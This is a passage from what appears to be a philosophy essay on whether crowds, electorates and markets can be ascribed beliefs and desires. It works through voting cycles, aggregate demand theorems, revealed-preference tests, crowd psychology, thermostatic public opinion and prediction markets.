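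Only the argument from patterns that outlast their members can support ascribing attitudes to a loose collective, since it requires neither leaders nor a procedure. It may apply to a market, though not to the crowd at the gate. Traders can produce the same price whether they agree about a candidate's chances or are evenly split between a high estimate and a low one. No description of a typical trader covers both cases, but an observer who ascribes an expectation to the market can ignore the difference. To show that this ascription is more than a convenient summary of the price, an interpretivist would need to use it to predict something that a simple rule about prices would not.

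## Incoherent collective behavior and the requirement of rationality

The claim that the bond market expects inflation to rise supports predictions only if the market doesn't also expect inflation to fall. Similarly, if an observer says that a shopper prefers tea to coffee and also coffee to tea, the description fits either purchase and so rules nothing out. This is why Dennett's observer begins by assuming rationality, and why Davidson's interpreter, following the principle of charity, treats the speaker as largely consistent. The requirement of consistency is a problem for anyone who ascribes attitudes to loose collectives, because people who are each consistent can collectively behave in ways that no consistent chooser would.

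In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit require an agent's attitudes to fit the facts, be consistent with one another and lead to appropriate action. One of their examples is a robot that stands fallen cylinders upright. If someone knocks a cylinder over, the robot should come to believe that it has fallen, and should not also believe that every cylinder is standing. Because it wants the cylinders upright, it should then set this one up. If the robot often failed in these ways, observers would have little reason to credit it with the belief or the desire.

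These conditions count against ascribing to humanity an intention to warm the planet. The ascription predicts some of what people do, but people also close coal plants, which an agent with that intention would not do. An observer could instead say that humanity wants both cheap energy and a stable climate, which would explain why people close some coal plants and keep others open. So one conflicting piece of behavior seldom shows that a collective has no coherent desires. The harder cases are those in which no single set of desires fits the behavior.

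### Votes that contradict each other

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, discovered such a case in voting. Suppose that three ministers can afford a road, a school or a tax cut, and rank them as follows:

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Road | School | Tax cut |
| Education | School | Tax cut | Road |
| Trade | Tax cut | Road | School |

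Two of the three ministers prefer the road to the school, two prefer the school to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the road. Each minister has a clear ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the ministers vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. An observer who wants to predict the result should find out who sets the order of the votes, because the majority has no top choice.

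The economist Duncan Black showed that cycles can't occur among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line, such as tax rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from his favorite in either direction. The ministers' options can't be arranged this way, because each option is somebody's last choice, including whichever one goes in the middle. Even without Black's condition, cycles may be uncommon in small groups. If three voters were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a cycle, or about 6%.

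Philosophers call the corresponding problem for judgments the discursive dilemma. The board considering a new plant faced it, because a majority accepted each of the two reasons for building, but a majority also rejected the plant. *Being and Becoming* suggests that Pettit came to emphasize his impossibility theorem with List more than the dilemma, partly because the theorem also applies to rules other than majority voting.

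A board can notice that its positions conflict and discuss them again. The people in a market take no votes and hold no meetings, but their purchases can conflict too.

### Two shoppers who don't add up to one

Suppose Dina and Eli each spend $12 a week on rice and beans. Dina always buys six kilos of rice first and spends whatever is left on beans. Eli always buys six kilos of beans first and spends the rest on rice. In the first week rice costs $2 a kilo and beans cost $1, and in the second week the prices are swapped.

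| | Dina buys | Eli buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: rice $2, beans $1 | 6 rice, 0 beans | 3 rice, 6 beans | 9 rice, 6 beans |
| Week 2: rice $1, beans $2 | 6 rice, 3 beans | 0 rice, 6 beans | 6 rice, 9 beans |

Each shopper is consistent, but no single rational shopper with $24 a week would have made both of the pair's combined purchases. In week 1 the pair paid $24 for nine kilos of rice and six of beans, when six of rice and nine of beans would have cost $21. A single shopper who always wants more of something would have chosen the first basket only if she preferred it, since she could have bought the second and had $3 left for more food. But in week 2 the pair paid $24 for the second basket when the first would have cost $21, so by the same reasoning she would have to prefer the second. No stable ranking of the baskets explains both choices.

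The contradiction arises because the change in prices helps one shopper and hurts the other. In week 2 Dina gets her rice for half the price and spends what she saves on beans. Eli now needs all his money for beans and has to give up rice. As a result, the pair buys less rice when rice becomes cheaper.

An observer could keep the idea of a single shopper by saying that her tastes changed between the two weeks. The same move would explain any purchases at all, so it predicts nothing about week 3. Yet week 3 is easy to predict for someone who knows how Dina and Eli shop. If rice costs *p* dollars and beans cost *q*, and neither costs more than $2, the pair will buy

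6 + (12 − 6q) / p

kilos of rice. Their joint behavior is perfectly regular, but it isn't the behavior of one agent with one set of desires.

### When a population behaves like one buyer

Economists who model a whole country as a representative agent need to know when this kind of contradiction can't arise. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, reviews the conditions they have found. In 1953, W. M. Gorman identified the classic one, which is that everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way. At prices *p*, the amount of a good that person *i* buys with income *m* must have the form

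aᵢ(p) + b(p) m.

The first term can differ from person to person, but *b*, which gives the effect of an extra dollar, must be the same for everyone. Adding up everyone's purchases gives A(p) + b(p)M, where *A* is the sum of the first terms and *M* is total income, so total purchases don't depend on who has the money. Dina and Eli break this condition because once they have their six kilos, Dina spends her next dollar on beans and Eli spends his on rice. A country would break it if a hungry family and a rich one spent an extra dollar differently.

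A different condition allows people's tastes to vary. Each person must divide spending between goods in proportions that don't depend on their income, and each person's share of total income must stay fixed when prices change. For example, if Dina always spent three-quarters of her money on rice and Eli always spent a quarter of his, the pair would always spend half of its money on each food, and its choices would never contradict each other. Kirman thinks few economists would find either condition plausible.

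Without such conditions, total demand can behave in almost any way. The main results concern an economy in which people trade goods they already own. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount she wants to end up with minus the amount she already has, so it is negative if she wants to sell. Sonnenschein (1972) showed in *Market Excess Demand Functions* that the total excess demand for a particular good can follow any polynomial over some range of prices, however many times the polynomial rises and falls.

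Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu extended this work. If Z(p) is the total excess demand for all goods at prices *p*, three properties carry over from individuals to the total:

- Z(p) is continuous, so it doesn't jump when prices change slightly.
- p · Z(p) = 0, which means that the goods people want to buy are worth as much as the goods they want to sell.
- Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive λ, so doubling every price changes nothing.

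Debreu proved in 1974 that nothing else has to carry over. For any function with these three properties and any minimum price above zero, there is a possible population whose total excess demand matches the function whenever all prices are above the minimum. Each member can have textbook preferences, always wanting more and liking mixtures better than extremes. Mantel showed in 1976 that this remains true even if everyone also divides spending in proportions that don't depend on income. The earlier condition doesn't prevent this, because people in this economy live off the goods they own, so a change in prices changes each person's share of total income.

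Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that a population can produce the same range of behavior even when all its members have identical preferences and almost identical incomes. An observer therefore can't infer that a society will act like one rational person just because its members are rational and much alike.

These theorems show what could happen, but not how often it does. They let the economist invent whatever population would produce a chosen pattern of demand, and real populations aren't selected that way. Kirman also describes results in which differences between people make their total behavior more orderly. In 1983, Werner Hildenbrand showed that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population than the one below it, a rise in a good's price will reduce total demand for it, even if it doesn't reduce every individual's demand. Kirman didn't accept that real incomes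 are distributed this way, but he reports that Hildenbrand later argued for the same pattern of demand without that assumption.

Jean-Michel Grandmont showed that total demand can be well behaved when people's preferences vary very widely, even if those people aren't rational, as long as they stay within their budgets. Shoppers who divide their money between coffee and tea at random are a simple example. So whether total demand looks rational depends heavily on how preferences and behavior vary across the population, and having rational members is neither necessary nor sufficient.

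Collective behavior that looks rational may stop looking so when circumstances change. Kirman cites Kupiec and Sharpe's model of margin requirements, which limit how much investors may borrow to buy shares. Kupiec and Sharpe could find a single imaginary investor whose choices matched the market's before the government tightened the rules, and another whose choices matched them afterwards. But the new rules affected only some investors, so predictions about the reform based on the first imaginary investor were misleading. This matters to interpretivists because people ascribe desires partly to predict what an agent will do in new situations. If an observer has to ascribe new desires to a market after every reform, those desires are closer to a summary of the market's past behavior.

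The single agent can also be very strange. Economists had found that total consumption in the United States responded less to changes in income than they would expect from one forward-looking household. One proposed explanation was that the representative household takes account of changes in income over the very long run, but Kirman objects that this means a consumer with a 100-year horizon. The economist Richard Clarida produced similarly smooth consumption by modeling people of different ages, each saving for an ordinary retirement. An interpreter who prefers the simplest adequate description may therefore do better to describe many ordinary people than a single agent who plans a century ahead.

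### Testing a country's purchases

The theorems don't show whether real populations contradict themselves, but economists can test this with data on prices and quantities bought. A buyer reveals a preference for one basket over another if she chooses it when she could afford the other. A record of purchases fails the test if a chain of such preferences leads from basket X to basket Y, but the buyer once chose Y when X cost less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a record passes if and only if every purchase is the best the buyer could afford according to some well-behaved utility function.

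A buyer can fail this test, although McGregor and colleagues showed that every system's behavior is optimal under some interpretation. Failure is possible because economists assume in advance that the buyer wants more of the goods on the list and that her tastes stay the same throughout.

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, applied the test to total consumption in the United States, and the figures passed. Swofford and Whitney (1987), in *Nonparametric Tests of Utility Maximization and Weak Separability*, got the same result with quarterly per-person figures that also covered leisure and money holdings. Taken at face value, these results suggest that an observer could ascribe one stable set of desires to the American population.

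They are weaker evidence than they seem, because growing incomes make the test easy to pass. Suppose that Dina and Eli each have $14 to spend in week 2 instead of $12. Shopping as before, they now buy eight kilos of rice and ten of beans. That basket would have cost $26 in week 1, when they had only $24 between them. They couldn't afford it then, so they didn't reject it, and their purchases in the two weeks no longer contradict each other, even though their tastes haven't changed. For this pair, a raise of just over 10% is enough to hide the contradiction.

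Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed judging such a test by how often someone choosing at random would fail it. If a single shopper had $24 in each of Dina and Eli's two weeks and was equally likely to choose any affordable way of dividing it, she would contradict herself only one time in nine. If her money more than doubled in week 2, she couldn't contradict herself, because every basket that used up the new budget would have been too expensive the week before.

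National figures often resemble this easier case. *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference* points out that total spending usually grows so much between periods, and relative prices change so little, that budgets rarely overlap in the way the test requires. A country could therefore pass the test year after year even if its population had no coherent set of desires.

Other studies suggest that the result also depends on how economists set up the test. *Revealed Preference and Time Series Analyses of U.S. Macroeconomic Aggregates* (2004) found that changes in how statisticians construct the US national accounts affected whether the figures passed, and that combining the figures into longer periods made the test less able to detect violations. Browning, in *A Nonparametric Test of the Life-Cycle Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, used a stricter test that also required the population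 to spread its spending over time as a single planner with perfect foresight would. Postwar figures for the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada all failed, although long stretches within them passed.

A failure is also hard to interpret, because national figures can't show whether the households themselves are inconsistent or whether they are as consistent as Dina and Eli and only their total is inconsistent.

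### How much incoherence is too much

An interpretivist can reply that strict consistency is too much to ask of anyone. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) surveys experiments in which researchers gave individuals a series of budgets to spend. In one of them, 57% of subjects contradicted themselves at least once. Studies of household purchases have also found frequent contradictions, though most were small. Since nobody concludes that these people have no desires, a few contradictions shouldn't be enough to show that a collective has none.

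Afriat devised an index that measures how serious such contradictions are. Choose a number *e* between 0 and 1, and count a purchase of X as showing a preference over Y only if Y would have cost no more than the fraction *e* of what the buyer spent. In symbols, the condition is

e (p · x) ≥ p · y,

where *p* stands for the prices at the time and *x* and *y* for the two baskets. Lowering *e* discards the comparisons in which the rejected basket was only slightly cheaper. The index is the highest value of *e* at which no contradiction remains. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1, and someone who scores 0.95 behaves as if she wasted up to 5% of her money.

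Dina and Eli's combined purchases score 21/24, or 0.875, because each time the pair spent $24 when the basket they rejected cost $21. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, examined the purchases of 38 long-term patients at a psychiatric hospital. The patients earned tokens to spend on things like cigarettes, candy and admission to a dance, and over seven weeks the experimenters doubled and halved some of the prices. Nine patients contradicted themselves. Eight scored between 0.91 and 0.99 and the ninth scored 0.81, so only one of the 38 did worse than the imaginary pair.

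The index supports the view that coherence comes in degrees, and it lets interpretivists compare how close different collectives are to having a single set of desires. But a high score is weak evidence of coherence if the budgets made contradictions unlikely. In a laboratory, the experimenter can choose budgets that overlap, whereas a country's budgets mostly move outward as it grows richer. The good record of national figures therefore doesn't show that countries are more coherent than the people in these experiments.

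A low score also means something different for a collective. A patient who contradicted himself may have made a mistake, and might have changed his order if a nurse had pointed it out. But Dina and Eli each spent every dollar as they wanted, and seeing the totals would give neither a reason to change a purchase. The pair's score implies that it wasted an eighth of its money, though neither member wasted any. When an individual makes a mistake, observers can treat it as a departure from the desires shown in the rest of his behavior. The pair's contradiction follows from what both members want, so it will recur whenever the same prices do.

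### Buchanan's objection

The economist James Buchanan thought it was a mistake to expect a society to be consistent. He was responding in 1954 to Kenneth Arrow, who had proved that no rule can turn every combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent social ranking while also meeting a few modest requirements, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result. Many readers took this as bad news for democracy. Buchanan objected that only something with ends of its own can be rational or irrational. Individuals have such ends, and complaining that a society's choices are inconsistent treats the society as an organism that exists apart from them.

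He even saw an advantage in majorities that change their minds. If the ministers choose the road this year, Education and Trade can vote together next year to replace it with the tax cut, and Finance and Education can later replace the tax cut with the school. No minister loses every time, and each policy gets a trial. A majority with fixed and consistent preferences could outvote the same minority forever.

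Buchanan's argument answers the charge that incoherent societies are defective, but an interpretivist can't use it to defend ascribing attitudes to a loose collective. Interpretivists can ascribe desires to Dina and Eli as a pair only if the pair is consistent, so an observer who drops this requirement no longer has grounds to say that the pair wants anything. Buchanan would have accepted that, since he thought only individuals had values.

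His objection has less force against organized groups, because people can have practical reasons for wanting a group to be consistent without thinking of it as an organism. A builder with a contract for the new plant needs the board to be consistent about wanting the plant, and can sue if it isn't. Nobody has a contract with Dina and Eli as a pair, and the grocer who sells them both rice doesn't need their combined purchases to look like one person's choices.

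## Crowds, electorates and markets as test cases

A model that treats a loose collective as an agent has to predict its behavior better than the best alternative model, and the best alternative is different for crowds, electorates and markets.

### From the group mind to the individual

The French writer Gustave Le Bon argued in 1895 that crowds have minds of their own. As Drury (2025) explains in *The Psychology of Crowd Behaviour*, theorists like Le Bon thought that people in a crowd lose their individual personalities and a primitive "racial unconscious" takes over, turning them into barbarians. Such a mind would be a poor candidate for the intentional stance because it would have impulses but no particular beliefs or aims, so an observer could predict little except disorder.

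The American psychologist Floyd Allport rejected the idea of a group mind in the 1920s. He held that only individuals have minds, and that a crowd merely brings out the drives they already have. Reicher (1984), in *The determination of collective behaviour*, argued that Allport and Le Bon made the same mistake. Le Bon thought crowds extinguish individual identity and Allport thought they accentuate it, but both assumed that people can plan what they do only on the basis of their individual identity. Neither could explain why crowds that form spontaneously so often keep to limits that make sense to the people in them.

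### Evacuations as flows of particles

For some crowds, the best rival to the intentional stance comes from physics. Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek (2000), in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, modeled people leaving a room as particles that repel one another. A person of mass *m* and velocity *v* obeys the equation

m dv/dt = m (v₀ − v) / τ + F,

where v₀ is the velocity at which the person wants to move, τ is about half a second, and *F* is the total force from walls and other people. The first term on the right speeds people up until they reach the velocity they want. Part of *F* represents their wish to keep their distance, and it grows rapidly as the gap between two people shrinks. With the values that Helbing and colleagues chose for an 80-kilogram soccer fan, someone who wants to walk at 1 meter per second comes to rest about 20 centimeters behind a person who is standing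 still. Someone who wants to run at 5 meters per second comes to rest about 7 centimeters behind. Once people touch, the model adds friction between them.

The researchers simulated 200 people leaving a room 15 meters square through a door 1 meter wide. People got out sooner as their desired speed rose to about 1.5 meters per second. Above that, they jammed in arches across the doorway, and the evacuation took longer. An observer who treated the crowd as a single agent that wanted to get out would have expected the opposite, because agents usually achieve more when they want something more and try harder. The particle model does ascribe a desire to each person, but only to move in a certain direction at a certain speed.

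Helbing and colleagues could find no suitable data on real escape panics to test their model quantitatively. Haghani and Ronchi (2023), in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*, compared the model with later evidence. Some experiments confirmed that rushing slows people down and others contradicted it. In one, participants told to push forward without aggression got out considerably more efficiently than those who left calmly and patiently. Haghani and Ronchi also point out that a person's desired speed is hard to define in a packed doorway, where nobody can move freely. A modeler who can't measure this speed may choose it to fit the results, as an interpreter might choose a desire.

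These problems count more against one model than against the general approach. Jams form when more people arrive at a passage than it can take, and an observer can predict jams from the width of the passage and the number of people, without ascribing attitudes to the crowd.

Particle models do less well at predicting where people go and how they treat one another. Helbing and colleagues also simulated 90 people in a smoky room with two exits they couldn't see. Each person combined his own direction with his neighbors' average direction. When everyone ignored their neighbors, they found the exits only by luck, and when everyone copied them, the whole crowd headed the same way and neglected one exit. More people escaped when they mixed the two. However, Haghani and Ronchi report that real people don't imitate one another blindly. How much they imitate others depends on things like how well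 they know the building and how urgent the situation seems.

People in emergencies also help one another more than the word "panic" suggests. Drury describes interviews with survivors of the 2005 bombings on the London Underground, most of whom had been among strangers. They shared water, gave first aid and let others leave ahead of them. Many recalled feeling united only after the explosion, when they realized they were all in the same danger. An observer needs to know how people see those around them to predict this behavior, and the equation leaves that out.

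### The St Pauls riot

In April 1980, a riot broke out in the St Pauls district of Bristol, England, after police raided a café. Reicher studied it and found that the participants hadn't lost their sense of self. According to Drury, they had shifted from their personal identities to one they shared with others in the crowd, which gave them a common idea of how to behave. Others quickly joined in when someone threw stones at the police, but when someone threw a stone at a bus, people criticized it and nobody followed. The Open University's *Social identities and the dynamics of crowds* adds that, for some participants, being from St Pauls meant being poor in a rich society, controlled by the police and exploited by financial institutions. It lists the police, financial institutions and symbols of luxury as the targets.

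An observer could explain the two stones by saying that the crowd blamed the police for its troubles but did not blame the bus company. This explanation is better than a particle model, which doesn't include targets, and better than Le Bon's or Allport's theories, which suggest indiscriminate violence. But the best rival is Reicher's own explanation, which ascribes the attitudes to individuals. In his account, each person follows the norms of a group she thinks she belongs to. When the situation is new, she works out those norms by watching people she takes to be fellow members. This explains the choice of targets and how the behavior spread. It also implies that people would be less likely to copy someone they regarded as an outsider.

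Reicher also inferred the participants' shared identity after the riot, when he already knew whom they had attacked. An explanation constructed to fit known behavior is open to the objection Dennett raised about his lectern. Later researchers have tested the theory on new behavior. In field experiments that Drury describes, people made aware of a shared identity walked closer together and more slowly than people in a similar crowd without one. In a virtual-reality evacuation, participants who identified less with the others were more likely to push them.

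Drury distinguishes a physical crowd, any gathering of people in one place, from a psychological crowd, whose members share an identity. A shopping center may contain no psychological crowd, and a stadium with rival supporters may contain two. The number can change during an event. If the police treat everyone at a demonstration as a threat, people who had little in common may come to see themselves as one group and fight back together. An observer who treated the demonstrators as a single agent from the start would make bad predictions before they united and better ones afterwards, and would need a theory about the individuals to predict when they would unite.

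### Groups that are almost agents

The St Pauls crowd acted together without having any procedure for making decisions. Roelofs introduces a category for such cases, between people who merely have the same attitudes and groups that are agents in their own right. On this account, people jointly want something when all or most of them want it and they are disposed to form a shared intention to get it. This requires three conditions:

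- **Common knowledge.** People must be able and willing to let one another know what they think. The five friends who stayed at home were able to but didn't, whereas soldiers whose communications have broken down can't.
- **Coordination.** People must be able to settle on plans that fit together. Two people who want to meet will fail if they can't agree on a place.
- **Incentives.** Each person must have enough reason to do her part, whether from loyalty or from fear of punishment.

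A village of a hundred people who talk regularly and care about one another might meet all three conditions. If its members also agree about many things, Roelofs calls the group quasi-agential. It will tend to act on its shared beliefs and desires. Unlike a full agent, however, it has nothing that makes its members correct contradictions among their joint attitudes, and it has no view on any question that divides them. An observer can ascribe more attitudes to the group by counting those that only a large majority holds, but this makes contradictions more likely, as happened with the board and the new plant.

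Roelofs accepts that someone could in principle explain everything such a group does by describing its members, but the description would have to include what each expects the others to think and do, and what the others expect in turn.

For a few hours, the crowd in St Pauls came close to meeting the conditions. People could see what others were doing, and Drury reports that members of a crowd who share an identity tend to trust one another, expect support and coordinate more easily. It was therefore reasonable to say that the crowd was against the police, as shorthand for an attitude its members held jointly. The evidence doesn't support ascribing to the crowd an attitude that its members lacked. A crowd squeezing through an exit often doesn't fit even Roelofs's category, and its movement is easier to predict from the size of the door than from any shared attitude.

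### The public as a thermostat

A national electorate is too large for most of its members to see or talk to one another, but its opinions can still change in a regular way. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that the public responds to policy as a thermostat responds to temperature. In simple form, the model is

R = P* − P,

where P* is the level of spending that the public prefers, *P* is the current level, and *R* is how much more it wants. Surveys give an indication of *R* by asking people whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount. If spending rises while P* stays the same, the public will ask for less of an increase, and eventually for a cut.

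The thermostat model makes predictions that some other explanations of public opinion don't. The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010) offered it as an alternative to the idea that Americans were turning to the right because moderate suburban voters would never see the world as liberals do. Both explanations fit a turn to the right after the government has expanded. But if the government then cuts spending, the thermostat model predicts that the public will turn back, while the explanation based on a fixed outlook gives no reason to expect this. The model also predicts opinion better than the rule that it will stay as it was last year, at least when policy has changed.

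Even so, the model supports only about as many attitudes as Dennett's simple thermostat has. In each area of policy, an observer can ascribe to the public a desire for a certain level of spending and a belief about whether the current level is too low or too high. The model leaves out why the public wants that level and how it would try to get it. Covering ten areas instead of one adds more attitudes of the same kind but doesn't connect them. An observer would have better grounds for ascribing a mind to the public if, for example, learning about a hospital shortage made the public want to spend less on roads.

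An observer also has to infer P*, because surveys rarely ask people exactly how much they would spend. Wlezien and Soroka (2019), in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, noticed that US welfare spending had grown while demand for more had stayed fairly steady. If only spending had mattered, demand should have fallen, so something else must have been pushing it up, and they looked to the economy for an explanation. This is a better way to rescue the model than adjusting P* to fit each survey, because economists measure the economy separately from public opinion.

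The best rival to treating the electorate as a single agent is a summative model in which each voter acts like a thermostat, wanting more spending when the budget is below her ideal and less when it is above. Suppose there are 100 voters, whose ideal budgets are $1 billion, $2 billion, and so on up to $100 billion. When the budget is $40 billion, 60 of them want it to grow. When it reaches $60 billion, only 40 do. The public has switched from wanting more spending to wanting less, although no voter has changed her mind about the ideal budget. The summative model also identifies the 20 voters who stopped wanting an increase, which a single-agent model can't do.

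*How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (Niskanen Center, 2022) reports Soroka and Wlezien's finding that the public as a whole responds to policy, including people who are not especially well informed. Newspapers and television give people a good indication of where policy is heading. A description of a typical voter therefore explains most of the pattern. In theory, the total could behave like a thermostat even if most voters didn't, because a well-informed minority might respond to policy while everyone else answered at random, and the random answers would largely cancel out.

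In *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, Broncano-Berrocal defends a theory that fits this result. On this theory, a group can believe something only if at least one of its members does, but "the group believes it" can mean different things. A belief is dominant if a significant share of the members hold it, operative if a significant share of the members with authority hold it, and authorized if enough of the people whose opinions settle the group's official position hold it. Two people may disagree about whether Facebook believes that remote work is inefficient, for example, because one is thinking of its employees and the other of its executives.

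In a population or a mob, the members' opinions often count equally, and then the three kinds of belief coincide. Broncano-Berrocal thinks that only a summative theory can account for such groups, since their members often don't know what the others think and haven't committed themselves to a common view. A drawback of the theory is that it implies the hiring committee didn't really believe Caleb was the best candidate. This problem doesn't arise for electorates, which have no official position apart from what voters think. The claim that the electorate wants less spending can be true simply because enough voters want less, and Wlezien's model helps predict when they will.

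### Bettors who add up to one Bayesian

A market can learn from experience even if none of its traders does. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied markets in contracts that pay $1 if some event occurs. They assumed that traders follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much to bet so that one's wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. If the price is π and a trader thinks the event has probability *p*, she should bet the fraction

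(p − π) / (1 − π)

of her wealth on the event when *p* is higher than π. When *p* is lower, she should bet the fraction (π − p)/π against it. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the price at which the bets balance is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose Fay and Gus have $60 each. Fay thinks an event has a probability of 0.8 and Gus thinks its probability is 0.4, so the price is 0.6. Fay bets half her money, which buys 50 contracts at 60 cents each. Gus bets a third of his, which buys 50 of the opposite contracts at 40 cents each. Once these bets are settled, they bet again on another event of the same kind.

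| | Fay's wealth | Gus's wealth | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $60 | $60 | 0.60 |
| If the event occurs | $80 | $40 | 0.67 |
| If it doesn't | $30 | $90 | 0.50 |

Now imagine one person who thinks that the probability is either 0.8 or 0.4 and finds both equally likely. She would estimate it at 0.6. If the event occurred, Bayes's rule would have her raise her confidence in 0.8 to

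(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3,

which is Fay's new share of the money, and her new estimate would be 0.67. The match is exact for any number of Kelly bettors with any beliefs, because each bettor's share of the wealth changes in the same way as a Bayesian's confidence in a hypothesis.

Fay and Gus haven't learned anything, since she still thinks the probability is 0.8 and he still thinks it is 0.4. The price moved only because money passed between them. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors whose beliefs they chose at random and kept fixed. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the bettors' wealth was spread almost exactly as a Bayesian's confidence would have been. A Bayesian who started with no opinion would by then have put the probability at 11/17, or about 0.65.

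The market also does nearly as well as its best trader. The researchers score forecasts by the same logarithmic rule that Orseau and colleagues used, in which lower is better. A market's total score is at most ln(1/w) worse than any trader's, where *w* is that trader's starting share of the wealth. For Fay and Gus this limit is about 0.69, no matter how many rounds they play or how the events turn out.

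The market is a stronger case for collective belief than the crowd or the electorate. A description of a typical trader wouldn't explain the learning, because no trader learns. The rule that the price will stay the same fails after every round. The rule that the price equals the share of rounds in which the event has occurred works well for the 100 bettors in the long run, but it would have put the price at 1 after the first occurrence in Fay and Gus's market. Someone who knew every trader's wealth and beliefs could predict the price perfectly, but for 100 traders she would have to use a long list of numbers, while the Bayesian description is a short rule.

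The result depends on how people bet. Many real gamblers bet only a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated traders who bet a fifth of the recommended amount, the price kept fluctuating, as if the market gave less weight to older outcomes. In the best fit they found, each outcome lost 4% of its weight per round, so one from 17 rounds earlier counted about half as much as the latest. An observer could still treat this market as a believer that gradually discounts old evidence.

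### What a price leaves out

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, warned against reading a price as the traders' average belief. He considered traders who care only about their average returns and therefore stake their whole budgets. If Fay and Gus bet like this, the price is 0.5, because each can buy 120 contracts at 50 cents. If the event occurs, Fay ends up with all $120, so the next price is Fay's own estimate of 0.8. The imaginary Bayesian would have gone only to 0.67. So whether the market follows Bayes's rule depends on the traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs.

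In a large market of this kind, if traders' budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, the price equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At a price of 60 cents, 60% of traders must put the probability above 0.6. The average belief could then be as low as about 0.36, if those traders are barely above 0.6 and everyone else is at zero, or as high as about 0.84, if they are certain of the event and everyone else is just below 0.6. In general, at a price of π dollars, the average lies between π² and 2π − π². The range is much narrower at extreme prices, and at 95 cents it runs from about 0.90 to just under 1.

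The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that, across a broad class of models, prices are usually close to the average belief. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied instead that supporters of these markets claim only that prices predict events well. The second reply is more useful to an interpretivist, who can say that the market has its own degree of belief, which needn't match the average.

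Manski's result is therefore mainly a problem for summative theories. Broncano-Berrocal counts markets among the groups with summative beliefs, and quotes a headline about the market starting to believe that Elon Musk would buy Twitter. He could take this to mean that traders with enough of the money thought so, since his theory gives some opinions more weight than others. In one of his examples, a group's rules give two experts five points each, so they outweigh eight other members with one point each. Weighting opinions explains the headline, but not a price that matches no trader's estimate, or one that changes when no trader's belief does.

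A harder problem for interpretivists is that prices also respond to things that aren't evidence, such as traders adding or withdrawing money, which happens all the time in real markets. Suppose Fay inherits $60 before the event is decided. She now has two-thirds of the money, and the price rises from 0.60 to 0.67, exactly as it would have if the event had occurred. Nobody has learned anything about the event, so a Bayesian with the market's initial opinion would have no reason to change it. An observer could predict the rise by tracking the money, but not by treating the market as a believer.

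The market also has no desires that its beliefs could help satisfy. Fay and Gus have $120 between them both before and after the event, so the pair gains nothing when the price turns out to be accurate. Each of them wants to make money, but that doesn't give them a joint desire in Roelofs's sense. He points out that people who each want the cake for themselves want different things. A market is therefore not even quasi-agential, though its prices can reflect more information than any of its members has.

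So an interpretivist can reasonably say that a market of Kelly bettors has something close to a belief about the event, as long as little money enters or leaves. This state responds to evidence as a belief should, and ascribing it lets us predict the next price from a shorter description than a list of the traders. But it explains only a price, whereas a person's beliefs combine with desires to explain many kinds of action.

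## Inferring what a society values from its regulations and taxes

Governments spend money and restrict what people can do, and these decisions look like signs of what a society wants. Economists use them to calculate implied valuations, the values that would make a society's policies rational. For example, they may calculate how much a country must be willing to pay to prevent a death. If the figures from many decisions were similar, an interpretivist could say that the country values lives at that rate, even if no citizen or official had ever thought of the number.

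### The value of a life implied by a rule

Suppose a safety rule costs *C* dollars and prevents *n* deaths. A government that adopts it seems willing to pay at least *C/n* per death avoided, and one that rejects it seems willing to pay at most *C/n*. Each decision gives only a lower or an upper limit, so an observer needs both adopted and rejected rules to narrow the range.

Now suppose the same government makes two decisions in one year:

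| Rule | Cost | Deaths prevented | Decision | Implied value per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory emissions | $200 million | 4 | Adopted | At least $50 million |
| Highway barriers | $30 million | 10 | Rejected | At most $3 million |

No single value fits both decisions. An observer who ascribed a value of $10 million to the government would expect it to adopt the barriers and reject the emissions rule, but it did the opposite. An observer who ascribed a value above $50 million or below $3 million would get one decision right, but so would someone who guessed that the government approves every proposal.

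The costs of real ways of saving lives differ by far more than this. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published economic analyses of measures that reduce the risk of premature death in the United States. They calculated each measure's net cost per year of life saved, revising the published estimates where they could to use the same definitions. The 587 measures ranged from some that saved more money than they cost to some that cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

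The economist W. Kip Viscusi used death rates in different industries and occupations to estimate what American workers think a year of life is worth. His figure is $600,000 to $800,000, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). Even after adjusting for the rough doubling of prices since 1995, the typical medical measure costs far less than this per year of life saved, and the typical toxin control costs far more.

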